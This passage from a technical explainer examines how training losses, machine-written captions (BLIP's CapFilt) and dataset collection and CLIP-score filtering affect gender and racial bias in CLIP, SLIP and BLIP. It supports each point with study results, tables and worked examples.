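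The image-only loss does not update the text encoder, so it cannot by itself link women to the word "nurse", but it can link people to whatever appears with them in photographs. If one view of a photograph shows a woman's face and the other shows the kitchen behind her, the loss is lower when the image encoder gives the two views similar embeddings.

The derivation for CLIP applies here too, with a second view in place of the text, so the ideal score is the pointwise mutual information of the two views. Suppose that 10% of women's photographs and 4% of men's have a kitchen in the background, and that the encoder can detect only the person's gender and the type of room. The ideal score between a face and a kitchen is then higher for a woman's face than for a man's by ln(0.10/0.04), or 0.92. A real encoder may learn a weaker link, because it can often match two views by details specific to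 the photograph, such as the lighting or a patterned wall.

If the extra loss moves embeddings of women closer to those of kitchens, words from captions about kitchens may score higher for photos of women taken elsewhere. But the loss could also weaken a stereotype. If it makes the encoder group people more by clothing than by gender, words from captions of men in suits will also score higher for photos of women in suits. The formula does not determine which effect is larger.

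Even if the encoder gives photos of two people similar embeddings, the photos can still match different words. If r is the cosine similarity between two image embeddings, their scores on any one text can differ by up to √(2 − 2r). At r = 0.99 this limit is 0.14, ten times the gap of 0.014 in the "boss" example. To rule out a gap of that size, r would have to be above 0.9999. The image-only loss also uses its own 256-number projection, and images that are similar there may not be similar in the 512 numbers that CLIP's loss compares with text.

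### Bias in models trained on images alone

*Image Representations Learned With Unsupervised Pre-Training Contain Human-like Biases* (Steed and Caliskan, 2020) tests two models that had learned from 1.2 million ImageNet photographs without their labels. One is SimCLRv2, a later version of SimCLR. The other is OpenAI's iGPT, which instead learns to predict a picture's next pixel.

Neither model has a text encoder, so pictures had to represent the concepts as well as the people. For example, the pictures for "pleasant" included a sunset, and those for "unpleasant" included a morgue. For each picture of a man or a woman, Steed and Caliskan took its average cosine similarity to career pictures and subtracted its average similarity to family pictures. The effect size d is the difference between the two groups' averages, divided by the standard deviation over all the people's pictures. A positive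 d matches the stereotype, and 0.8 conventionally counts as large.

| Association tested | Pictures per group | SimCLRv2 | iGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with career, women with family | 40 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Men with science, women with liberal arts | 40 | −0.10 | 0.44 |
| White people with tools, Black people with weapons | 6 | 1.38 | 0.86 |
| Light skin with pleasant, dark skin with unpleasant | 7 | −0.19 | 1.26 |
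| Thin people with pleasant, fat people with unpleasant | 10 | −0.30 | 1.67 |

The career result is the most reliable of these. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (Brinkmann, Swoboda and Bartelt, 2023) ran the same test on six models trained by different image-only methods and found a positive d in all of them, from 0.14 to 1.41. The weapon result is much less reliable. In the same paper, d was −1.11, 0.59 and 0.13 for the small, medium and large versions of iGPT. Steed and Caliskan's results also depend on the choice of pictures. With six faces per group, iGPT associated African Americans more with pleasantness than European Americans (d = −0.62, not statistically significant). With 40 pictures per group, the result strongly favoured white people (d = 1.16).

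Steed and Caliskan suggest that the models learned these associations from how web photographs portray people, but they did not test this by changing the photographs. Brinkmann and colleagues did so by using an image generator to replace men with women and women with men in ImageNet pictures. They then trained models from scratch with the 159,393 new images added. The career effect fell from 1.25 to 1.04 for MoCo, a contrastive method similar to SimCLR, but rose from 0.50 to 0.55 for MAE, which learns to fill in hidden parts of a picture. The new images made up only a ninth of the training set, so this is a weak test of how much the data matters, but it shows that the same change in data can have different effects under different losses.

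In *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022) compared eleven image-only methods on 39 association tests, keeping the data and encoder design fixed. At a significance threshold of 0.01, the contrastive models, including SimCLR, showed between 8 and 12 biases each, while a model trained to detect how far an image had been rotated showed none. However, Brinkmann and colleagues found fewer biases in models that match views than in models that reconstruct pixels. SimCLR's loss therefore looks worse than some image-only alternatives and better than others, at least by the number of significant results.

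### Colour changes and skin tone

The colour changes might make SLIP's encoder less sensitive to skin tone. Two views of one face can differ in hue and brightness, so training the encoder to match them favours other features. *Planckian Jitter* (2022) describes how, for images in general, training with such colour changes makes the learned features less sensitive to hue, saturation, brightness and contrast.

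Some results fit this conjecture. In Steed and Caliskan's skin-tone test, SimCLRv2, which trains with colour changes, scored −0.19, while iGPT scored 1.26. Brinkmann and colleagues measured −0.13, −0.11 and −1.09 for three models that match views, and between 0.96 and 1.31 for three that predict or reconstruct image content. But the two kinds of model differ in their whole training task, and every score comes from the same few faces.

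The association tests may also be measuring brightness. Sirotkin and colleagues ran them on an untrained network, which had learned nothing about people, and still detected many biases. For 13 of these biases, they shuffled the pixels within the pictures for one pair of concepts, which destroyed the content but kept the mix of light and dark. Eleven of the biases remained. They note that the "pleasant" pictures and the pictures of light skin both contain brighter pixels. A model that ignores brightness could therefore score low on the skin-tone test without treating people any more equally.

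SLIP's text loss also works against the effect because it uses pictures with their original colours. Where captions mention race, it still rewards the encoder for detecting skin tone. Training SLIP with and without the colour changes and comparing the results on faces would test the effect directly, but there seems to be no published test of this kind.

### CLIP and SLIP on the same data

Training CLIP and SLIP on the same pairs and giving them the same bias tests would isolate the effect of the image-only loss on bias. Berg, Hall and colleagues (2022) did part of this experiment for gender in *A Prompt Array Keeps the Bias Away*. They ranked faces by similarity to phrases such as "a photo of a smart person", using models trained on the 15 million Flickr pairs with and without the image-only loss.

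They used two measures, MaxSkew and NDKL, which are both zero when the genders appear in the target proportions. MaxSkew is the logarithm of the larger of two ratios, one for each gender, between its share of the top 1,000 faces and its target share. NDKL averages the mismatch between actual and target shares over the first face, the first two faces, and so on through the whole list, with more weight on the top.

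| Encoder | MaxSkew, CLIP | MaxSkew, SLIP | NDKL, CLIP | NDKL, SLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.259 | 0.231 | 0.115 | 0.117 |
| ViT-L | 0.255 | 0.206 | 0.112 | 0.066 |

If the target is an equal share for each gender, the MaxSkew figures mean that the more common gender made up about 65% of the top-ranked faces for both CLIP models, 63% for the smaller SLIP model and 61% for the larger one. NDKL improved only for the larger encoder.

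Berg and colleagues conclude that image-only training can reduce bias, but their evidence is limited to one pair of models at each size. Their MaxSkew results for four of OpenAI's CLIP models, which share a loss and a training set but have different encoders, range from 0.185 to 0.233, a spread about as large as SLIP's bigger improvement. The Flickr models are also poor at recognizing facial expressions. On a test with seven emotions, Mu and colleagues' ViT-B models scored 17.3% with CLIP and 19.6% with SLIP, both below the chance rate of 24.7%.

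Berg and colleagues did not test this set of models for racial bias. Other researchers have compared SLIP with CLIP and BLIP on race and American identity, but those models were trained on different data.

A fuller comparison would not require new training, because SimCLR, CLIP and SLIP models trained on the Flickr set already exist in three sizes. In *Using Multimodal Deep Neural Networks to Disentangle Language from Visual Aesthetics*, Conwell, Hamblin and colleagues (2024) used these models to predict people's beauty ratings of 900 pictures. Averaged over the sizes, SLIP explained 6.7 percentage points more of the explainable variation in ratings than SimCLR did, while CLIP and SimCLR did not differ significantly.

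Researchers could run the gender and race tests on the same nine models. Comparing SLIP with CLIP would show the effect of adding the image-only loss, and comparing SLIP with SimCLR would show the effect of adding captions. Tests that use only pictures would work on all nine models, but tests that use words would work only on the CLIP and SLIP models. No published study seems to make these comparisons for both gender and race. Researchers would also need to repeat the training runs to separate the effect of the loss from random variation.

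## BLIP: matching, caption writing and machine-made captions

For two of BLIP's three losses, matching and caption writing, the text network combines the words with the picture. BLIP also trains on captions written by an earlier version of the model. The losses affect how BLIP uses associations in its training text, and the machine-written captions change that text.

### One text network with three modes

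BLIP has an image encoder and a text network that can run in three modes, one for each loss.

| Loss | What the text network processes | What the finished model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive | The text alone | Search large collections quickly |
| Matching | The whole text together with the image | Judge whether a text fits an image, and reorder search results |
| Language-modelling | The image and the words written so far | Write captions and answer questions |

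The second and third modes both use cross-attention layers, which let each word draw on information from every patch of the image. The two modes differ in their self-attention layers, which let words draw on each other. In the second mode, BLIP judges a complete text, so each word can draw on all the others, while in the third, BLIP writes the text, so each word can draw only on the words before it.

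The encoding and writing modes share all their weights except those for self-attention. Li and colleagues found that this cut the model from 361 million parameters to 252 million and worked as well as sharing nothing. After fine-tuning on COCO, the model ranked a correct caption first for 78.4% of test images with these weights shared and 78.3% with none shared. Sharing the self-attention weights too lowered this to 77.3%. Because the weights are shared, an association that BLIP learns by writing captions could also affect how it judges whether a text fits an image.

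BLIP starts from pretrained weights, whereas CLIP starts from random ones. BLIP's image encoder was first trained on ImageNet, and its text network starts from BERT, a language model trained on text alone. Hirota, Nakashima and Garcia (2022) note in *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* that earlier studies found gender bias in BERT. BLIP may therefore have some gender associations before it trains on any image-text pairs.

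### Contrastive loss with soft targets

In CLIP's loss, the target probability is 1 for an image's own text and 0 for every other text in the batch, even one that fits the image well. BLIP uses softer targets, a method from ALBEF, an earlier Salesforce model that Li, Selvaraju and colleagues (2021) describe in *Align before Fuse*. The training program keeps a second copy of the model, which changes slowly. At each step, the copy's new weights are 99.5% its old weights and 0.5% the main model's. If y_k is CLIP's target for text k and q_k is the copy's probability for it, the new target and the loss for one image are

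target_k = (1 − α) · y_k + α · q_k

L = −Σ_k target_k · ln p_k

Here p_k is the main model's probability. The program does the same for each text across the images and averages the results for the two directions. ALBEF set α to 0.4.

Suppose a photograph's own caption is "nurse at work" and the batch also contains "woman in hospital scrubs". If the copy gives these captions probabilities of 0.60 and 0.35, their targets become 0.84 and 0.14 instead of 1 and 0. If the main model also gives the second caption 0.35, the downward push on this near-match falls from 0.35/T to 0.21/T, where T is the temperature.

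These targets can introduce words about people that the original caption omits. *Align before Fuse* gives "young woman" as an example. A stereotype could also lead the copy to favour the wrong text, such as one about a nurse for a photograph of a female doctor.

Soft targets seem to slow learning without changing what the ideal model learns. Once the copy and the main model agree, the average push on a text is (1 − α)(π − p)/T, where π is the correct probability and p is the model's. With α at 0.4, this push is 60% as strong as in CLIP's loss, and it still reaches zero when p equals π. The ideal score is still pointwise mutual information, so soft targets should not add a lasting stereotype that the captions lack. But the model could take longer to correct a wrong association it picks up early in training.

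### Matching loss with hard mismatches

The matching loss has the same form as SigLIP's. It is −ln m for a true pair and −ln(1 − m) for a mismatch, where m is the model's predicted probability of a match. BLIP pairs each image with one mismatched text and each text with one mismatched image, so there are two mismatches for each true pair.

The program picks mismatches at random from the batch, with higher odds for those with higher contrastive similarity. For the earlier photograph captioned "a woman repairing a bicycle", the other texts in the batch might be "a man repairing a bicycle", "a man riding a horse" and "a bowl of soup", with similarities of 0.28, 0.20 and 0.05. At a temperature of 0.07, the program would pick the caption about the man repairing a bicycle 74% of the time and the one about soup 3% of the time.

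Hard mismatches force the model to make fine distinctions between similar people, which could strengthen or weaken stereotypes. If the wrong caption describes the same activity but a different gender, the model has to use evidence of gender, either from the person or from objects that usually appear with one gender. If the wrong caption gives the same gender but a different occupation, gender doesn't help, and the model has to use clothing or tools.

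The way BLIP picks mismatches also limits what the matching loss can learn. If the contrastive scores were ideal and the batch were large, the texts picked for an image would follow the same distribution as its real texts. Nothing would separate true pairs from mismatches, and the best answer would be a probability of one third for every pair. More generally, the ideal judgment is roughly

ln[ m / (1 − m) ] = ln[ p(x,y) / (p(x) p(y)) ] − s/T + constant

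The first term on the right is the pointwise mutual information in the data, and s/T is the contrastive model's estimate of it. The matching loss therefore mostly trains the model to correct the contrastive encoders' errors. In the earlier "boss" example, captions use the word four times as often for men as for women. If the contrastive encoders exaggerate this to eight times, the ideal matching odds for "boss" are half as high for men as for women. If they understate it as twice, the ideal matching odds are twice as high for men. Combining the two scores would bring the model back to the fourfold association in the captions, but would not remove it.

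### Learning to write captions

The language-modelling loss trains BLIP to predict a caption word by word. The probability of a sentence is the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it, and Vo extends this formula to text that also depends on an image. The loss is minus the logarithm of that product:

L = −Σ_t ln p(w_t | w_1, …, w_{t−1}, image)

Li and colleagues also use label smoothing of 0.1, which spreads a tenth of the target probability over the whole vocabulary and keeps the model from assigning too much probability to any one token.

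The caption-writing loss rewards BLIP for mentioning things as often as people do, including race or gender. Unlike the contrastive loss, it does not divide by how common a text is. If human captions name race for 30% of Black people and 2% of white people, a model that minimized this loss perfectly would learn those two rates.

The captions also depend on how the program picks words from the model's probabilities. Beam search looks for the most probable whole caption. Nucleus sampling picks each word at random from the smallest group of most probable words whose combined probability reaches a threshold, which was 90% for BLIP. In an invented example, a photograph shows a nurse from behind, and the model gives "woman" a probability of 72%, "person" 20% and "man" 8%. Beam search will usually write "woman". Nucleus sampling drops "man", because the other two words already pass 90%, and writes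 "woman" 78% of the time and "person" 22%. Either method can therefore strengthen a tendency in the captions, and the loss plays no part in this.

These effects on stereotypes are inferences from the formulas. To test them, researchers would have to train BLIP with and without each feature and compare the social bias of the resulting models. There seems to be no published experiment of this kind.

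### CapFilt

One of BLIP's web images came with the text "from bridge near my house", and the captioner wrote "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset". Li and colleagues used a procedure called CapFilt, short for captioning and filtering, to replace or supplement such texts:

1. They pretrained BLIP on the original texts.
2. They made two copies of the model and fine-tuned both on COCO, whose photographs have five human-written captions each. One copy trained with the language-modelling loss and became the captioner. The other trained with the contrastive and matching losses and became the filter.
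3. The captioner wrote one caption for each web image.
4. The filter judged both the web text and the machine-written caption, and discarded any text that it classified as unmatched.
5. They added the remaining pairs to the human-annotated ones and pretrained a new model on the result.

CapFilt's filter discards pairs based on the model's judgment of whether the image and text match, rather than on low CLIP similarity, as other dataset builders do. The table shows results for 14 million images, with the share of COCO test images for which the fine-tuned model ranked a correct caption first.

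| Training text | Texts rejected by the filter | Correct caption first |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | No filter | 78.4% |
| Original text, repeated to match CapFilt's amount | No filter | 78.3% |
| CapFilt, beam search | 19% | 79.6% |
| CapFilt, nucleus sampling | 25% | 80.6% |
| CapFilt, nucleus sampling, captioner and filter sharing weights | 8% | 79.8% |

Longer training does not explain the gain, because repeating the original text had no benefit. Captioning and filtering each helped less alone than together. With 129 million images, CapFilt raised the result from 79.6% to 81.9%. Nucleus sampling did better than beam search even though the filter rejected more of its captions. Li and colleagues suggest that its captions, which are more varied and surprising, contain more new information.

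In the last row, the captioner and filter shared weights during fine-tuning. The filter rejected only 8% of texts, and the new model was worse. Li and colleagues attribute this mainly to confirmation bias: the filter accepts the captioner's mistakes. Fine-tuning them separately reduces the problem, but both still start from the same pretrained model and learn from the same COCO captions. If those captions taught both that a person in a kitchen is probably a woman, the filter might accept "a woman cooking" for a picture of a man.

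CapFilt is thus a second way for bias to enter BLIP, because the model that relabels the web images learns from a small set of human captions. CapFilt raised the number of training texts from 15.3 million to 24.7 million. It can remove original texts but not add any, so at least 9.4 million of the 24.7 million, or 38%, were machine-written. Salesforce released the resulting dataset, so researchers could train one model on the original texts and another on CapFilt's and compare their biases, but no such comparison seems to exist.

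### The human captions in COCO

In *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning*, Zhao, Wang and Russakovsky (2021) had crowdworkers label the perceived gender and skin colour of 28,315 people in COCO's validation images. The workers labelled 47.4% male and 23.7% female, and were unsure or disagreed about most of the rest. They judged 61.0% to have lighter skin and 8.1% darker skin. Only 226 of the 15,762 images (1.4%) mainly showed a darker-skinned woman, so a captioner has few examples of how people describe such women.

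Caption writers named race for 0.03% of the people who appeared white and 0.54% of those who appeared Black, an 18-fold difference between two very low rates. Gender words are much more common in captions than words for other social attributes. CapFilt may therefore add many gender words and few race words to BLIP's training text. This would strengthen or weaken the model's associations with gender but hardly affect its associations with race labels. Zhao and colleagues also found 1,691 profane words in the human-written training captions, including racist, homophobic and sexist language.

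People also described similar scenes differently depending on the skin colour of the people shown. Zhao and colleagues collected 876 images of lighter- and darker-skinned people, in pairs that were otherwise as alike as possible, and trained classifiers to tell the two groups apart from the captions alone. The score is the chance that a classifier ranks a random caption from one group above a random caption from the other, so 50% is no better than guessing.

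| Captions | Classifier using overall meaning | Classifier using common words |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 68.9% | 61.8% |
| Six captioning models | 52.2–56.3% | 62.8–68.0% |

Most of the difference in meaning between the two groups disappeared in the models' captions, perhaps because these are plainer than the human ones. The difference in word choice remained and may have grown, although the human score has a margin of error of 3.8 points. Some differences in word choice look harmless, such as using "road" more often for one group and "street" for the other.

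Five of the six models never used a racial term, though some equally rare words did appear in generated captions. The sixth used racial or cultural terms for 14 images. For 10 of these, the human captions contained no such term, so these words can be the model's own guesses. For example, it mentioned a Mexican restaurant in its caption for a picture of a farmers' market.

### Captioning models that exaggerate the bias in their training text

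Hirota and colleagues designed LIC (leakage in captioning) to test whether captioning models add bias beyond what they learn from COCO. They replace words such as "woman" and "he" with a neutral marker, then train a classifier to guess the pictured person's gender from the remaining words. The score is the classifier's average confidence in the right answer, counting wrong guesses as zero, so random guessing gives 25 on a scale of 100. LIC is the machine captions' score minus the human captions' score.

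The human captions scored 38 to 40, so they reveal a good deal about gender even without gender words. Captions from nine models scored 43 to 51. LIC was positive for every model, from 3.7 to 11.8 for gender and from 4.5 to 8.6 for skin tone. With another text encoder in the classifier, the lowest gender result fell to −0.8, so the evidence of bias amplification is weaker for the least biased model.

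One of the nine models had an added loss, the Equalizer, that forces it to base gender words on the person in the picture. The loss reduced the rate of wrong gender words from 12.9% to 7.7% but raised LIC from 7.2 to 11.8, which means the rest of each caption became more typical of the gender it named. Counting wrong gender words doesn't measure that change.

Hirota and colleagues also tested images with both the person and the object most associated with gender hidden. Captions from the model OSCAR still scored 39.0, compared with 48.5 for the full images. They conclude that the language model produces much of the bias. That may be partly right, but the rest of the scene was still visible, and a kitchen or a sports field can also be a cue to gender.

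BLIP was not among these nine models, but Nair, Tokas and Kerner (2025) tested it on COCO in *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?*. Their measure separates two directions of influence. A woman in the image might make the caption more likely to mention a knife, or a knife might make it more likely to include the word "woman". For the second direction, a score of 0 means that objects influence the gender or race in BLIP's captions as much as in human ones, and the maximum is 100.

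| How much of the person is hidden | Gender | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0 | 15.6 |
| Part | 17.3 | 17.9 |
| The person's outline | 28.8 | 23.4 |
| The whole box around the person | 33.4 | 31.2 |

BLIP relied on objects more than human captions did, even when the person was fully visible, and its reliance grew as more of the person was hidden. This makes stereotyped captions most likely for small, blurred or turned-away figures, which are common in web photographs. But measures of amplification can give conflicting results. LIC for gender fell from 11.3 with the person visible to 0.1 with the whole box hidden. Nair and colleagues argue that LIC does not detect the shift because it does not separate the two directions. Their own measure is approximate because it treats the object as the only relevant information in a caption.

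The balance of men and women in the captions may matter too. *See or Guess* (2024) trained BLIP on Flickr photo captions that mentioned men about five times as often as women. In a test set made up mostly of women, BLIP described women as men in 13.9% of 2,034 cases. It is unclear how much the skew contributed, because the two models BLIP was compared with had trained on the same captions.

### Machine-written captions as training data

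Researchers have kept using machine-made captions since BLIP because they improve results. *Low-hallucination Synthetic Captions for Large-Scale Vision-Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that 100 million rewritten captions were significantly better for pretraining than the original alt text. Captioning models are now much larger, and many write a paragraph instead of a sentence.

In *From Descriptive Richness to Bias*, Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2024) measured how these longer captions affect gender bias. They compared COCO's human captions with machine-enriched captions for the same images from three methods, CapsFusion, FuseCap and ShareGPT4V. CapsFusion uses ChatGPT to merge the original caption with one from a BLIP-family captioner. FuseCap merges the original with the output of several vision models, and ShareGPT4V uses captions from GPT-4 with vision. They fine-tuned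 a pretrained BLIP-family model on each set and examined the captions it generated for new images.

| Captions | Average length in tokens | Wrong gender, training captions | Wrong gender, model's captions | LIC, training captions | LIC, model's captions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, human | 11 | 0% | 3.1% | 0 | 5.5 |
| CapsFusion | 17 | 1.4% | 4.2% | 1.2 | 6.3 |
| FuseCap | 40 | 3.2% | 4.8% | 14.3 | 17.3 |
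| ShareGPT4V | 166 | 2.5% | 3.4% | 17.4 | 14.3 |

Models trained on the three enriched sets all made more gender errors and had a higher LIC than the model trained on human captions. CapsFusion, the closest to CapFilt, raised LIC by 0.8, much less than the 5.5 that the model added after training on human captions. This suggests that short machine captions may add little gender bias beyond what human captions already cause. However, the study tested fine-tuning on COCO images, whereas CapFilt supplies millions of captions for pretraining on web images.

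The much higher LIC for long captions is harder to interpret. Longer captions contain more details that the gender classifier can use, including accurate descriptions of clothes and hair, so LIC could rise without any added stereotype. The gender errors are clearer evidence of harm. Some captions invented people of another gender, such as a smiling man beside a woman eating dinner.

Machine captions can also be more negative for some groups than for others. Girrbach and colleagues had InternVL3-8B, a 2025 model, describe the people in LAION-400M in plain, objective language. Only 0.1–0.3% of the descriptions contained a crime-related word, but the rate was nearly three times as high for men as for women, and twice as high for people perceived as Middle Eastern as for people perceived as white. They note that the images also differ between groups, since pictures of people who look Middle Eastern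 often show signs of armed conflict. They conclude that the captioner's effect is small, but it is hard to separate from the effect of the images without comparing captions of pictures that differ only in the person's perceived gender or ethnicity.

Some developers use more than one model to write a caption. For *Xray-Visual Models* (2026), an internal model trained on Facebook and Instagram videos wrote captions that improved retrieval but made video classification less accurate. The developers suspected that repetitive phrasing was the cause, so they used a Llama language model to rewrite the captions. Each added model is another possible source of bias, because the rewriting model can change how a caption describes people without access to the picture. *TextTeacher* (2026) trains image models with the help of machine-written captions. It warns, without measuring the effect, that a captioner's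 gender, racial or cultural biases could pass into the image features, where they may be hard to detect.

Developers can also use a small set of human-written captions to correct a captioner. *A Multimodal Recaptioning Framework to Account for Perceptual Diversity Across Languages* (2025) used about 10,000 captions by native speakers to make machine captions closer to how speakers of other languages describe pictures. This scored 0.6 to 0.8 points higher on the paper's main tests than just making the captions more varied. The same approach might work for gender and race, using human captions that describe every group in the same way.

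### Offensive alt text

Machine captions can also remove bias that the web text contains. *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023) found inoffensive pictures whose alt text described sexual violence against women. Nothing in such a picture would lead a captioner that works from the image alone to produce that text, so replacing the alt text would mean that an ordinary photograph of a woman is no longer paired with violent words.

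Singla, Yue and colleagues (2024) measured this kind of change in *From Pixels to Prose*. They had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write new captions for 16 million web images, then ran these and the originals through an automatic toxicity detector, which flagged 0.75% of the original captions and 0.13% of the new ones. Insults fell from 0.26% to 0.06%, and attacks on a person's identity from 0.07% to less than 0.01%. The rates fell even though Gemini's prompts sometimes included the original alt text.

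Some of this improvement may not carry over to BLIP. Gemini's service blocks certain harmful content, while BLIP's captioner learned from COCO captions, some of which contain slurs. A toxicity detector also looks only for offensive language, so it would not flag the stereotype in "a woman cooking" as a caption for a picture of a man. CapFilt keeps any web text that its filter classifies as matching the image, so an insulting description of the person pictured could stay in the training data beside a polite machine-written caption.

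## How image-text pairs are collected and filtered

Most images on the web never reach a training set. Developers decide which websites to search, which languages to accept and how closely a text must match its image. Each decision can remove some people's images more often than others', before training begins.

### CLIP's search queries

OpenAI has never released CLIP's 400 million image-text pairs, and the textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) still lists them as unavailable, so outsiders can't check who appears in them. Radford and colleagues did describe how they chose the pairs. They looked for pairs whose text contained at least one of 500,000 queries, and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The queries were every word that occurs at least 100 times in the English Wikipedia, two-word phrases with high pointwise mutual information, the titles of popular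 Wikipedia articles, and any entries not already included from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.

This list can favour people whom English Wikipedia covers. A famous footballer's name may itself be a query, while a local player's picture enters the dataset only if its caption contains some other query. A reconstruction by Meta shows that the limit of 20,000 can make this difference very large.

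*Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the query list and applied it to Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. About half of the English pairs matched at least one query, which left 1.6 billion. No text matched 114,000 of the queries, and the 16,000 most common ones produced 94.5% of all matches. The query "photo" matched 54 million texts.

To apply the limit, Xu and colleagues give each pair one chance of selection for every query in its text. If n_q is the number of texts that match query q, the probability of keeping the pair is

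p(keep) = 1 − Π_q ( 1 − min(1, 20,000 / n_q) )

Suppose "nurse" matches 2 million texts. A picture captioned "nurse photo" then has a 1% chance of selection through "nurse" and a 0.04% chance through "photo". If the caption also contains a well-known person's name, and that name is a query with 15,000 matches, the program always keeps the pair. Adding the name therefore makes the pair about a hundred times as likely to be kept. OpenAI may have applied its limit differently, so this example shows only a possible effect of such a rule.

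The limit also doesn't balance social groups. The queries "man" and "woman" would each contribute about 20,000 pairs, but most pictures of people would come from other queries, in whatever proportions they appear on the web.

### The Flickr photographs used for SLIP

SLIP's training set started as 100 million Flickr photographs. Many had a title such as "20160716_113957.JPG" or a description that listed only camera settings. Radford and colleagues kept the photographs with a title or description in ordinary English, which left 15 million. Mu and colleagues trained SLIP on this subset and picked the title or the description at random as the caption.

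The language rule selects photographs by the language of their captions. A photograph of a wedding in Jakarta stays in the set if a guest describes it in English, but not if the couple describe it only in Indonesian. Visitors' pictures of a country could therefore outnumber residents' pictures, and their captions could mention what visitors find unusual. This effect is plausible, but neither paper measured it.

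### BLIP's six sources

Li and colleagues combined two sets of human-written descriptions with four collections from the web.

| Source | Images | Texts | Kind of text |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO | 113,000 | 567,000 | Written by annotators |
| Visual Genome | 100,000 | 769,000 | Written by annotators |
| SBU | 860,000 | 860,000 | Web photo captions |
| Conceptual Captions | 3 million | 3 million | Alt text, with names generalised |
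| Conceptual 12M | 10 million | 10 million | Alt text, with personal names replaced |
| LAION | 115 million | 115 million | English alt text selected by CLIP score |

The first five sources make up the 14-million-image set, and LAION brings the total to 129 million. Li and colleagues used only LAION images whose shorter side is longer than 256 pixels. This rule probably favours websites that publish large pictures, such as news sites and shops.

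Google researchers built both Conceptual sets from alt text. *Conceptual 12M* (Changpinyo, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) describes several filters that the two sets share. One discards images that set off a pornography detector, and another discards texts with no noun or no determiner such as "the". A third requires some overlap between the text and the tags that Google's image-recognition service assigns to the image. An existing model therefore affected these sets too. If the service doesn't recognise a garment or a dish, it can't supply the matching tag, and the filter may discard an accurate text.

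Conceptual Captions replaces a name with a more general description, so "Harrison Ford" and "Calista Flockhart" both become "actor". Conceptual 12M replaces every personal name that Google's language software detects with a single marker meaning "person". Changpinyo and colleagues did this to protect people's privacy, and it changed about a quarter of the alt texts. "Person" is much more common in Conceptual 12M than in Conceptual Captions, and "actor", "artist" and "player" are rarer.

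Replacing names removes some information about gender and ethnicity, because a model can no longer link faces to "Harrison" or "Calista". But the marker that replaces them can itself become associated with gender. If captions name 30% of the men pictured and 20% of the women, the marker's ideal score is higher for men by ln(0.30/0.20) ≈ 0.41. CLIP's loss would then reward a link between men and the general word for a person, even if no caption writer used that word more for men than for women. The detector may also miss more names from some languages than from others, leaving those names in the text.

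Changpinyo and colleagues briefly checked Conceptual 12M for bias by examining which words occur near terms for gender, age, race and ethnicity. They saw "no large biases" and called the study preliminary. They examined only the pairs left after filtering, so they could not tell whose pictures the filters had removed.

### Filtering by CLIP score

For LAION-400M, the non-profit LAION collected images and alt text from Common Crawl and kept the English texts. It used OpenAI's CLIP to compute the cosine similarity between each image and its text, and dropped every pair below 0.3. Schuhmann (2021) says in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* that human evaluation determined this threshold. *LAION-5B* (2022) extended the method to 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion have English text.

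An existing model thus determines what later models can learn from. Xu and colleagues point out that this passes on information from CLIP's private training data. When a BLIP model is trained on LAION images, most of its web images have been selected using a CLIP model trained on OpenAI's 400 million pairs, even though BLIP never had access to those pairs.

Suppose that two groups' captions fit their pictures equally well, but CLIP gives the first group's pairs a score of 0.32 and the second group's 0.28. A threshold of 0.30 then keeps all of the first group and none of the second. In practice scores vary within each group, so suppose instead that they follow a normal distribution around these two averages, with a standard deviation of 0.04. If the groups start out equal in size, the results are:

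| Threshold | First group kept | Second group kept | Second group's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 98% | 84% | 46% |
| 0.30 | 69% | 31% | 31% |
| 0.36 | 16% | 2% | 13% |

The same difference in scores matters much more when the filter is strict. If the second group starts with 20% of the pairs instead of 50%, a threshold of 0.30 cuts its share to 10%.

The filter can also strengthen associations. In the earlier "boss" example, the gap in cosine similarity was 0.014. If pairs with "boss" average 0.300 for men and 0.286 for women, with the same spread as before, a threshold of 0.30 keeps 50% of the men's pairs and 36% of the women's. If the data started with equal numbers of men and women, it had four "boss" captions of men for each one of a woman before filtering, and has 5.5 after. A model trained on the filtered pairs would learn the stronger association, and using that model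 as the next filter would exaggerate the association again.

LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after a researcher found that it contained links to suspected images of child sexual abuse. The cleaned replacement, Re-LAION-5B, has about 5.5 billion pairs. LAION matched links and images against lists of known illegal material and removed 2,236 links, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025). The clean-up was not meant to change which groups the CLIP filter favours.

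### Whose pictures the CLIP filter removes

Researchers can't tell from a finished dataset what a filter removed. Girrbach and colleagues, for example, labelled the people in LAION-400M, whose images had all passed the filter already. Auditing a filter also requires the pairs from before filtering. *DataComp* (2023), a benchmark for comparing filters, provides these in CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion pairs from Common Crawl.

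Hong, Kohno and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, applied DataComp's CLIP filter to CommonPool's small version of 12.8 million pairs. They kept the 30% of pairs with the highest scores, a threshold of 0.243 for the CLIP model they used. They then compared how much of each group's data the filter removed, identifying groups by words in the text, faces in the images, and the language and website of each pair.

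| Pairs | How Hong and colleagues identified them | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| All | | 70% |
| English text | Language detector | 52% |
| Text with "woman" or "women" | Keyword search | 39% |
| Pictures of men | Similarity to labelled faces | 72% |
| Pictures of women | Similarity to labelled faces | 75% |
| Pictures of Black men | Similarity to labelled faces | 65% |
| Pictures of Black women | Similarity to labelled faces | 71% |

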